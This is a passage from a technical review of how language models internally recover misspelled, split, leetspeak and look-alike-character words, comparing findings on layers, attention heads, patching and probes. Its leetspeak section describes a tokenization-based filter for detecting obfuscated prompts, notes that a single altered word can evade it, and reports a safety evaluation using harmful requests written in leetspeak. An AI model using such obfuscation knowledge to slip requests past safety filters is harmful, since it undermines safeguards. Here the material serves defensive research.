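This result is ambiguous because of the misspellings used. When the first token is just the two swapped letters, as with "ew" in "ewather", its last letter is also the first letter of the correct word. The head may be passing on the "w" at the end of "ew" or contributing to the "w" at the start of "weather". Misspellings with a change in the middle of the word would distinguish between these explanations.

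The author warns that the result may not extend to other typos and that other heads may take over when one is missing. The author also notes that the measure misses cases where the model writes the correct word in several tokens. The experiment excludes context by design, so it can't rule out other ways the model might correct typos in full sentences.

### Dedicated repair or general word building

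The evidence favours a general word-building mechanism over a dedicated repair circuit. The merging head seems to do the same job as the early attention that Busigin and Pinter studied in Llama2-7B, which brings in the first piece of a split word. They copied the outputs of three heads in the model's second layer from a well-assembled word into a badly assembled one. This closed 39% of the gap between the two, compared with 53% for the whole attention layer. All the words in that experiment were correctly spelled, so a small group of heads can be important for building words without being specialized for typos.

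This also explains why Tsuji and colleagues found few typo heads in the earliest layers of Llama 3, where the LessWrong study found its merging head. If the head responds equally to "you / neg" and "y / oung", the split-word control cancels its score. Their method isolates what typos require beyond ordinary word building, so it excludes the components that may contribute most to repairing typos.

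Models can also tolerate damaged input without specialized heads. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied a small model that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and trained it only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they tested it on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced, it often still predicted the next number. Removing four, six or all eight heads from a single layer left accuracy close to normal when averaged over layers, though that average could hide one layer that matters a great deal.

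The comparison with spelling is loose. A sequence of 40 or more numbers contains many intact examples of the rule, so the model can ignore the damaged ones, but a misspelled word doesn't come with intact copies. Garg and Beck also tested scrambled spelling in larger pretrained models, but they used activation patching and probes and did not remove any heads.

A direct test would be to remove the typo neurons and measure accuracy on correctly spelled words split into pieces. Tsuji and colleagues built a set of definitions with such words, but they report ablation results only for the clean and misspelled definitions. If accuracy fell as much on the correctly spelled "y / oung" as on the misspelled "you / neg", the neurons would be helping to build words from pieces in general. A much larger fall on "you / neg" would be the first good evidence that part of the model specializes in repairing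 typos. The Qwen 2.5 models are the most promising place to look for this.

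## At what depth does recovery happen, and why do measurements disagree?

Estimates of the depth at which models recover altered words range from the first layers to the last. Kaplan and colleagues could read misspelled words most often around the middle of Llama2-7B, while Tsuji and colleagues found many of Llama 3's typo neurons in the last fifth of its layers. Such results can differ because the experiments measure different things. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured three things in the same models: where altered text changes the hidden states most, where restoring the clean hidden states repairs the answer, and where a small trained adapter helps.

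The experiments used Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly on GSM8K mathematics problems. The alterations were typing errors, scanning errors, changes to spacing and capitalization, speech-like substitutions, and homophones (words that sound alike). Typing errors affected 5% of characters, so a five-letter word had a 23% chance of containing at least one.

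### How far altered text moves the hidden states

The first measure is layer-wise representation divergence. Labiosa and colleagues average the hidden states of all tokens in the clean text, do the same for the altered text, and compute

divergence(ℓ) = 1 − cos(clean average at layer ℓ, altered average at layer ℓ).

This measure is 0 when the two averages point the same way. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts with different numbers of tokens, but the result describes the whole prompt rather than the altered word. It would stay above 0 even if the model recovered every word perfectly. For example, the hidden state at "you" in "youneg" can't contain information from the rest of the word, but it still counts towards the average.

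To summarize each model, they calculate how much of the initial divergence is gone by the last layer:

share absorbed = (divergence at the embeddings − divergence at the last layer) / divergence at the embeddings.

A divergence that starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.06 gives 40%. The results on GSM8K fall into two groups:

| Alteration | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
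| Typing errors | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Scanning errors | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Spacing | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Capitals | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech-like substitutions | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Homophones | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |

Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B reduce the early divergence by 21% to 60%, a pattern Labiosa and colleagues call spike-and-suppress. In the other three models, the divergence is small in the early layers and mostly grows with depth, which they call late accumulation. Homophones are the exception, perhaps because they are correctly spelled words, so the model has nothing to reassemble.

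The near-zero figures are odd because the table has no negative ones, which the formula gives whenever the divergence ends higher than it began. Either negative values were counted as zero, or the divergence fell after the embeddings and then rose back almost exactly to where it started. The first explanation seems more likely.

A second summary avoids this problem by dividing the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5, the ratio rises with model size, from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. It is 2.08 for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.29 for Llama-3-8B, though these two also come from different releases. The ratio rises with size for every alteration in both families. But it would also rise if the early layers diverged less, so these results don't prove that larger models end up further from the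 clean text.

The shape of the curve seems to depend on the model rather than the task. Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the only models tested for this, each had a curve of nearly the same shape on GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

### Where restoring clean hidden states repairs the answer

Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching on problems that a model solved from clean text but not from altered text. They replaced the altered text's hidden state at one layer with the one from the clean text and counted how many answers became correct. As a check, they replaced the hidden states at every layer at once, which should restore nearly all the correct answers. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if this check restored at least 80% of them.

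Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) passed. Gemma-2-9B restored 60%, Qwen2.5-7B 67% and Mistral-7B at most 65%. One possible reason for the lower scores is that "young" is one token and "youneg" is two, so token positions in the clean and altered runs don't match one to one. Labiosa and colleagues don't explain how they matched the positions.

Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and no longer helped by layer 18. In Llama-3-8B, it worked best at layer 1 and still helped through layer 8. Both models have 32 layers. The pattern was different in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which was tested separately and passed the check with 85%. Patching restored an average of 73% of answers in the first third of its 48 layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. The best single layer was 23, about halfway through. Patching in random values also restored 20.5% of this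 model's answers, so the clean information can't account for all of the effect.

Early patches may also work better for a reason unrelated to where recovery happens. As the model writes out its solution, each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. Patching the whole prompt at layer 3 lets new tokens attend to the clean version in nearly every layer, whereas patching at layer 28 leaves them attending to the misspelled version in most layers. Better results from early patches therefore show that removing the error before it spreads helps, but not that the model normally repairs misspellings in those layers.

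Labiosa and colleagues then compared the two measures layer by layer. The rank correlation between divergence and patching success was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, so patching helped least in the layers where the texts differed most. The correlation was −0.75 in Mistral-7B, 0.39 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B, but none of these three models passed the check.

The evidence for a negative correlation is thin. It rests on two models, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model's layers amount to only 3 to 5 independent observations, because neighbouring layers behave alike. With five independent observations, the two measures would fall in exactly opposite order by chance once in 120 times, so the reported p-values below 0.001 overstate the strength of the evidence.

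The result for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with its spike-and-suppress label. If divergence and patching success were both highest in the early layers, they should be positively correlated. Both findings could be right if the divergence drops sharply within the first few layers and then slowly rises again without reaching its starting level.

### Where a small adapter helps

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that researchers train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters on altered GSM8K problems with correct solutions, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on altered problems, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs:

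| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | not trained | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Most of the adapters made the models worse, and the best ones barely helped. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B are left out because Mistral's results depended on an unsuitable training setting and the adapters hardly affected Gemma.

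Labiosa and colleagues explain the harm as "cascade disruption", in which an adapter in an early layer disturbs everything that later layers compute. They confirmed that adapters change the hidden states of clean text from their own layers onwards, and that the total change is largest for the earliest adapters. But in Phi-3.5, adapters in layers 10 to 14 did more harm than earlier ones, lowering performance by more than five points, compared with about one point for those in layers 0 to 9. Patching had worked best at layers 1 to 8 of that model, so the best layers for patching were not the layers where adapters did the most harm either.

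A simpler explanation for much of the loss is that the training made the models worse at mathematics in general. Adapters in all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 11.4 in Llama-3-8B and 14.1 in Qwen2.5-7B, about as much as on altered problems. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, nearly all the effects were close to zero.

Labiosa and colleagues also report an error in their earlier tests that reversed a result. A limit of 100 tokens had cut off many written solutions, and the scoring treated these as empty. One adapter appeared to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points under that limit, but lowered it by 3.5 points when the model had enough tokens to finish. The adapter results are useful for deciding where to retrain a model, but they provide little evidence of where a model recovers words by itself.

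### Larger divergence does not mean more wrong answers

Labiosa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 on text with inserted characters, swapped characters and neighbouring-key typos. Llama-3-8B diverged more at the last layer (0.066 to 0.105, compared with 0.016 to 0.023 for Phi-3.5), but it kept more of the answers it had got right on clean text (87 to 90%, compared with 60 to 72%).

The comparison between models is rough because hidden states cluster more tightly in some models than in others. Comparing problems within one model avoids this. In Phi-3.5, the problems that the model stopped answering correctly after the alterations and those it still answered correctly showed almost the same divergence through layer 14. A gap opened around layers 20 to 27 and reached 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations near the final layer for most alterations. With a gap of half a standard deviation, two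 bell curves still overlap by about 80%, so divergence is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer will be wrong. In all five models, the gap also appears so late that it may be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, approached the question through the direction in which hidden states move. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and a typing error can change a block or break it apart. In four models, they calculated

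d(wrong) = average for clean questions answered wrongly − average for clean questions answered correctly

d(typo) = average for misspelled questions − average for clean questions answered correctly.

Misspelled questions shifted the model's hidden state in a different direction from the one associated with wrong answers, whether or not the model answered correctly. Typos therefore don't simply push the model into its usual state for a wrong answer. Lee and Lee measured at the layer where clean and misspelled questions differed most, so their result doesn't show at what depth the shift begins. It does show that the hidden state for a misspelled question can remain clearly different from the clean one when the answer is right.

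### Comparing texts with different numbers of tokens

A measure can also report a large difference because it compares the wrong tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2, they compared clean and altered hidden states with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

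X and Y are tables of hidden states from one layer, X for the clean text and Y for the altered text. Each row is a token position, and each column has its average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the positions relate to one another in the same way in both texts, even if one set of vectors is rotated or rescaled. Chan and colleagues also removed the five most variable columns to keep a few very large numbers from dominating the score.

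The formula pairs row 1 with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on. A misspelling that adds a token breaks this pairing for the rest of the text:

| Position | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | young | you |
| 3 | swan | neg |
| 4 | sleeps | swan |

Even if the model recovers "young" perfectly at "neg", CKA compares "neg" with "swan" and "swan" with "sleeps". Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens to make the tables the same size, but they point out that this doesn't line up the matching tokens. One extra token near the beginning can misalign more than a hundred others.

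In one study, character errors and typos gave the lowest CKA scores, while shuffled tokens kept fairly high ones. Shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged and disturbs only one stretch of text, so the ranking partly reflects how well the tokens of the original and altered texts line up. The perturbations also differ in strength. At a rate of 30%, a five-letter word has an 83% chance of containing at least one wrong character, while random token replacement changes 30% of the tokens.

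Measures of the output disagree too. At the 30% rate, typos changed GPT-2's continuation of the text more than random tokens did (0.80 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But random tokens raised its average prediction error more, from 3.92 to 8.57, while typos raised it to 7.19. With 5% typos, prediction error rose slightly more in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, but with 30% it rose about 0.5 less. Chan and colleagues caution that the two model families use different tokenizers, so their errors per token are not strictly comparable.

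Patching has the same problem with positions. Chan and colleagues patched only texts with random or shuffled tokens, not misspellings. Garg and Beck patched misspelled text in larger models, but they excluded every example in which the number of tokens changed, which probably removed many misspellings of common words. They also patched mainly every fifth layer, which is too coarse to locate a step that happens in the first two or three layers.

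Other researchers avoid the problem, but their methods have drawbacks. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues compare the last token of the altered word with the clean word, which leaves out the rest of the sentence. Labiosa and colleagues average over the whole sentence, but a word split into three tokens counts three times.

### The depths side by side

The table lists the available estimates side by side. It omits Chan and colleagues because their CKA scores for typos don't compare matching positions.

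| Study | Model | Alteration | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Typos in LLMs* | Llama-3.2-1B | First two letters swapped | Removing one attention head | First layer of 16 |
| Busigin and Pinter | Llama2-7B | Correct word cut in two | Copying one attention output | Second layer of 32 |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Llama-3-8B | Surface errors | Patching the hidden state | Best within layers 1–8 of 32 |
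| Labiosa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Typing errors | Patching the hidden state | Best at layer 23 of 48 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Gemma3-12B, Qwen3.5-9B | Common misspellings | Word first readable with iLens | About 21% of the way |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama2-7B | Letters swapped, deleted or inserted | Word most often readable with the logit lens | Around layer 15 of 32 |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | One token per letter | Share of words readable | Most in early layers |
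| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | One token per letter | Share of words readable | Gradual rise |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | One token per letter | Share of words readable | About a quarter early, most in middle to late layers |
| *Word Form Matters* | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Scrambled letters | Similarity to the clean word | Still rising at the last layer |
| Tsuji and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Inserted character | Location of typo neurons | Many in the first fifth and the middle |
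| Tsuji and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | Inserted character | Location of typo neurons | Many in the last fifth and the middle |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5, Gemma-2-9B | Six kinds | Largest divergence | Early |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Six kinds | Largest divergence | Late |

The measurements disagree largely because they detect different things. Experiments that interfere with attention between the pieces of a word find the strongest effects in the first few layers. Readouts of the word itself succeed later, after the model has combined the pieces. Readouts also give different figures depending on what they report. The 21% is the average depth at which a word first becomes readable, while layer 15 is where the most words are readable at once.

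The estimates that place recovery deepest in the model come from similarity and divergence at the last layer and from typo neurons in late layers. All three may also reflect the model's next prediction.

The depth of recovery also depends on how many tokens a word is split into. Busigin and Pinter cut correctly spelled words into two to six tokens and patched the hidden state at the last one. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers before the patch closed 80% of the gap, and each further token added less than one layer. A misspelling such as "de / vel / p / oment" should therefore take more layers to assemble than a word cut in two, even without any difficulty caused by the wrong letters. In Yang and colleagues' letter-by-letter test, long words were also harder to recover than short ones, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which at its best layer recovered 86% of two-letter tokens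 but only 39% of those with five or more letters.

### Is recovery earlier in Gemma than in Llama?

Three results in the table suggest that Gemma handles altered text earlier than Llama. This comparison combines separate experiments by three teams, none of which compared its results with the others'. Gemma 2 has more typo neurons in its early layers, it absorbs part of the divergence that builds up in Llama, and more of its words are readable in early layers when the input is split into single letters. Qwen 2.5 resembles Llama on the first two measures, and on the third its share of readable words rises gradually.

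The agreement is suggestive but not strong evidence, because all three methods would agree by chance one time in four if each were equally likely to favour either family. The experiments also used different versions of Llama, altered words in different ways and, in one case, used a Gemma model without chat training. Tsuji and colleagues found the pattern less stable when they put typos in 16 words of each definition instead of one. Gemma 2 then had fewer typo neurons in its early layers and more in its late ones.

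Several results place recovery in Llama's early or middle layers, which contradicts the idea that it happens late. Kaplan and colleagues found that misspelled words are most often readable in the middle layers of Llama3-8B, as they are in Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. The merging head in Llama-3.2-1B is in the first layer, and patching works best at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. Newer Gemma models also don't seem to recover words earlier than Qwen. With iLens, words first became readable at almost the same relative depth in Gemma3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B.

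Yang and colleagues' removal experiment helps to explain the conflict. Only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, but removing those words from the early layers onwards greatly reduced accuracy. Removing words only from the later layers, after most had become readable, made little difference. So the model had apparently used the information it needed before those later layers, and the late rise in readable words is weak evidence of when recovery matters.

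The results would be consistent if all these models assemble words early and differ mainly in what happens afterwards. In Gemma 2, the representations of the altered text may then stay closer to those of the clean text, while in Llama the two diverge as the model prepares its output. Testing this would require using the same method and the same misspellings on both families, and measuring at the last token of each altered word.

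Within a model family, early recovery goes with robustness. Yang and colleagues found that larger Gemma and Qwen models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy when the input was split into letters. On ARC-Easy, Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7 points and Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5. This relationship does not hold across families. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had broadly similar recovery curves, but Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3.

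## How do models read digits and symbols that stand for letters?

Unlike typing errors, leetspeak substitutions follow a system. In "m4t3r14l", for example, digits replace some of the letters in "material" that they resemble. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a typical mapping: "a" becomes 4, "b" 8, "e" 3, "g" 6, "o" 0, "s" 5 and "t" 7, while "i" and "l" both become 1. The result can be ambiguous, since "tail" and "tall" both become "7411", which is also an ordinary number.

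A text-only language model receives "4" as a token, without the shape that makes it resemble an "A". The token's embedding is learned from training text in which 4 is nearly always a number. The model can learn that 4 stands for "a" only from text in which people use it that way or explain the convention.

People can rely on the shapes instead. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested Spanish students who had no previous knowledge of leetspeak, 28 in one experiment and 24 in another. The students decided as quickly as possible whether a string was a real word. Just before it, another string flashed up for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. The table shows their average response times to real words, in milliseconds:

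| String that flashed up before MATERIAL | Example | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word | MATERIAL | 651 | 558 |
| Digits that resemble the letters | M4T3R14L | 655 | 563 |
| Symbols that resemble the letters | M△T€R!△L | 649 | 556 |
| Digits that don't resemble them | M6T2R76L | – | 599 |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 668 | 607 |

Seeing the leetspeak form of a word first helped people recognize the word almost as much as seeing the word itself. Symbols worked just as well as digits, so the benefit came from their resemblance to letters. The experiments measured how much faster people recognized a correctly spelled word, not how well they understood whole sentences of leetspeak. Perea and colleagues suspect that the effect would be weaker for strings made only of digits, such as "7411".

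Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, found a limit to this ability in 37 English-speaking students. Seeing "484NDON" first helped the students recognize "abandon" more than seeing "676NDON" did. But "HRHNDON", in which H resembles A and R resembles B, helped hardly more than "DWDNDON", probably because readers see H as the letter H rather than as an A.

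Chat models seem to learn look-alike characters, or *homoglyphs*, one at a time. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognize some homoglyphs but not others. Most of the models failed on a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

### What the tokenizer does to a leetspeak word

Many tokenizers separate letters from digits before they join any characters into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer also cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits. It turns "m4t3r14l" into seven tokens:

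m / 4 / t / 3 / r / 14 / l

"Material" is normally a single token, but the tokenizer can't apply any of the joins that build it when digits or symbols separate all the letters. A lighter version such as "mat3rial" keeps longer runs of letters and is closer to an ordinary substitution typo. Look-alike Cyrillic letters also break up a word, because Cyrillic and Latin letters rarely appear side by side in ordinary text and the tokenizer has learned few joins between them.

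Zychlinski and Kainan use this fragmentation to detect altered prompts. They compute

characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text,

which is 8 for "material" as one token and 8/7, or about 1.1, for "m4t3r14l". Their filter flags any prompt that falls below a threshold. They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its plain form and in five altered forms, one of which was leetspeak:

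| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on leetspeak | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 1.2% |

So nearly every leetspeak prompt averaged fewer than three characters per token, and nearly every plain prompt was above the threshold.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the last column is an estimate based on its other results. With each tokenizer, the filter has the same accuracy on leetspeak as on three of the other alterations. This suggests that the errors come from the plain prompts, which all these comparisons share. Plain prompts make up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means that the filter wrongly flags about 0.8% of them.

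Even a low false-alarm rate matters when altered prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were in leetspeak, a filter that flagged 0.8% of plain prompts would raise about eight false alarms for every correct one. The actual rate could be higher than 0.8%, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

They also replaced every letter that has a digit in their mapping, whereas a single "h4cker" in a long plain prompt would barely change the average. To catch such cases, they propose moving a window of about five tokens through the text, but they give only an example and don't measure how often this flags ordinary names, numbers or code.

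The filter also confuses altered English with plain Chinese and Arabic, because all three have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan separate the two languages from English by adding a check with the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. They did not test altered Chinese or Arabic text.

### Memory or inference

A model could get from "n00b" to its meaning by connecting 0 with "o" or, if the form is common in the training text, by learning it as a word in its own right. Such forms occur in the kind of text models learn from. In *Does It Capture STEL?*, Wegmann and Nguyen (2021) collected 100 sentences from Reddit comments with number substitutions such as "d00d" and "str8". A model can't read "str8" by shape, because 8 normally stands for "b" but here stands for a sound.

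A model would have to infer the word behind a new form such as "m4t3r14l". It might treat 4 as "a", 3 as "e" and 1 as "i", then match the letters to a word it knows. Or it might ignore the digits and guess the word from the remaining letters and the context, as a person might with "m_t_r__l".

Several comparisons could distinguish these explanations:

- If the model relies on memory, it should read common leetspeak forms much better than rare ones with the same number of substitutions.
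- If it infers the letters, replacing 4 with an unrelated digit such as 6 should make the word much harder to read. If it ignores the digits, this should make little difference.
- Inference might also leave a trace in the hidden states, with "a" becoming readable at the position of "4". This is most likely after other leetspeak words, because the model can't yet use the letters that follow.

The available studies don't include this set of comparisons, but they do provide evidence about models' knowledge of spelling, which is one requirement for inference.

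### What models know about the spelling of their tokens

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested whether a token's embedding contains its spelling, even though the model doesn't use the spelling to look up the embedding. Their probe was a small model that had to spell out a token letter by letter from its embedding. They trained it on 32,000 vocabulary items and tested it on 1,000 others.

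The probe spelled 31.8% of the new tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for GPT2-Medium and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. It spelled none when random vectors replaced the embeddings. Some of this success came from related words, since a probe that has seen "dog" can easily guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close neighbours and words with the same dictionary form from the training set, the scores fell to between 16.5% and 19.5%. The embeddings of these early models therefore held enough information to spell about one in six tokens correctly.

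Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, set an easier task and investigated how models learn which letters a token contains. Their probe had to decide whether a token contains a given letter, and guessing would score 50%. They matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. The probe scored 84.0% on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 75.5% on the smaller GPT-2.

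They then trained small models of their own on altered web text. Some used ordinary byte-pair tokens, and others treated each whole word as a token:

| Training text | Byte-pair tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary item replaced by its own random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

In the second row, the text keeps its grammar and meaning, but the spelling of a word is no longer related to what it means. Normally "slip", "slide" and "slope" start with the same letters and have related meanings, and endings such as "-ed" have a grammatical function. Accuracy drops sharply without these links, so they must be an important source of spelling knowledge.

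The last row is more surprising, because random letters contain no patterns to learn. The remaining information comes from the tokenizer. When it splits "abcd", it may produce "a" and "bcd" if it joins "b" and "c" first, or "ab" and "cd" if it joins "c" and "d" first. The letters inside tokens therefore affect which tokens occur next to each other, and a model can learn these patterns.

Spelling rules also help in normal text. When Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, the probe did no better than chance on blocks that began a word (50.1%) but scored 80.3% on later blocks, whose letters depend partly on the block before.

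These results show how a model could know the letters of "material", but not how it could know that 4 stands for "a". Sato and Sasano left out all tokens that contain digits. The order of joins is unlikely to help with digits, since many tokenizers never join them with letters. A model could still learn the connection from leetspeak in its training text, where 4 appears between the same letters as "a" does.

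### How often models understand the result

Small open-weight models differ enormously in how well they read leetspeak. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave five of them 300 harmful requests in several spellings. A larger model judged whether each response showed a failure to understand the request. For plain text, this happened 0.3% of the time. The rates for altered text were:

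| Model | Leetspeak | Cyrillic look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.3% | 18.3% |
| All five | 36.5% | 6.3% |

In some failures, models read the digits as numbers instead of letters. For example, Mistral 7B interpreted "573p-by-573p", which stands for "step-by-step", as the size of an image in pixels.

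The figures are approximate and could be too high or too low. A short refusal counted as understanding, even though a model can refuse without having read the whole request, so the figures may overstate how well cautious models understand. On the other hand, a human annotator confirmed only 19 of 29 sampled failures on leetspeak and other heavily altered prompts. Maddula also added emojis to the altered prompts and ran compressed versions of the models, which may have made them worse at reading unusual text.

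The two alterations replaced many of the same letters, so the choice of letters probably doesn't fully explain the gap between them. One possible reason is that several Cyrillic look-alikes, such as those for "a", "o" and "t", also sound like their Latin counterparts. A model could learn these pairs from names written in both alphabets, without seeing any text that substitutes one letter for the other.

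Larger models can restore most altered texts without a single error. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) asked models to recover the original text after characters had been replaced with look-alikes, such as "α" for "a". GPT-5 restored 91% of the texts without error and GPT-4 restored 79%, compared with 12% for Qwen2.5-32B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. This measure is strict, and Qwen2.5-32B usually came close. Its answers averaged 0.94 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

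These scores don't show what happens in the hidden states, because a model can also work out the letters in its written reasoning. GPT-5 used an average of 7,694 tokens per text. OpenAI's o4-mini restored 20% of the texts with a low reasoning setting and 47% with a high one.

### Evidence from inside the model

Layer-by-layer measurements of leetspeak and look-alikes are scarce. Hou and colleagues tested look-alikes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 39,831 English words and replacing each letter with a Unicode look-alike 90% of the time. At every layer, they trained a probe on the last token's hidden state to predict how often each letter occurs in the word, counting look-alikes as the letters they stand for.

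The probe did poorly on the embeddings, improved sharply within the first two or three layers, and then levelled off or declined slightly until about layer 20 of 28. After that, its accuracy on altered words rose again. It did best on normal words, less well on altered ones, and worst on random letters.

The early rise fits the evidence that attention gathers the pieces of a word in the first few layers, but it doesn't show that the model connects "α" with "a". The probe was trained on altered words, so it could have learned that connection itself from hidden states that only encode an "α". A correct letter count also doesn't identify a word, since anagrams have the same letters. Even the advantage over random strings may come from the probe learning that some letters often occur together in English.

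*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared hidden states for standard American English with those for dialects and noisy text. In every case, similarity was low at the embeddings, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell near the output. Leetspeak may follow the same pattern, though this evidence is indirect. Similarity is also a poor guide to comprehension. Among changes that preserved the meaning, rewriting text in African American English left the final hidden states most similar to the originals but lowered accuracy the most.

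The findings about early attention are the most likely of those on typos and split words to apply to leetspeak, because heavy leetspeak reaches the model almost one character at a time, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, the model has to combine the pieces. The extra tokens should also delay recovery by a few layers, as they do when correctly spelled words are split.

These recovery rates don't apply to heavy leetspeak, because the typos and scrambled words in the experiments kept all or nearly all of their letters. "M4t3r14l" has lost half of its letters, including every vowel, and no two of the remaining letters are adjacent. Light leetspeak such as "mat3rial" is closer to the words in the experiments, but the experiments don't test whether the resemblance between "3" and "e" helps a model.

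## When does recovery fail, and does the model still register the misspelling?

About a third of the misspelled words in Kaplan and colleagues' tests never became readable in any layer of Llama2-7B, and fully scrambled words stayed well short of their clean forms even in a 70B model. Recovery can fail because the tokens preserve too little of the word, the altered form is another word, the text contains too many altered words, or the model was trained on little text in the language. A model can also answer correctly while its hidden states still contain a trace of the misspelling.

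### Too little of the word survives

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, sorted misspellings by what they do to a word's tokens. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older models with 11 to 125 million parameters. The test words were adjectives that express praise or criticism. Some contained a typing error in the middle, and others had repeated letters, as people write them on Twitter. Comparing the tokens of the clean and the altered word gives five types:

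| Type | What happens to the clean word's tokens | Example | Clean tokens | Altered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Its only token disappears | taaasty | tasty | ta, aa, sty |
| Complete | All of its several tokens disappear | stunn | s, tun | stu, nn |
| Partial | Some survive, and new ones appear | efectiveness | effect, iveness | efe, ect, iveness |
| Additive | All survive, and new ones appear | hilariousss | hil, ario, us | hil, ario, us, s, s |
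| Missing | Some disappear, and no new ones appear | insstantial | ins, ub, stan, tial | ins, stan, tial |

The name "intact" refers to the clean word, which the tokenizer leaves in one piece. The missing type was too rare to test. For the other four, Li and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered word. As a baseline, they used the similarity between the clean word and "the":

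| Type | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Complete | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
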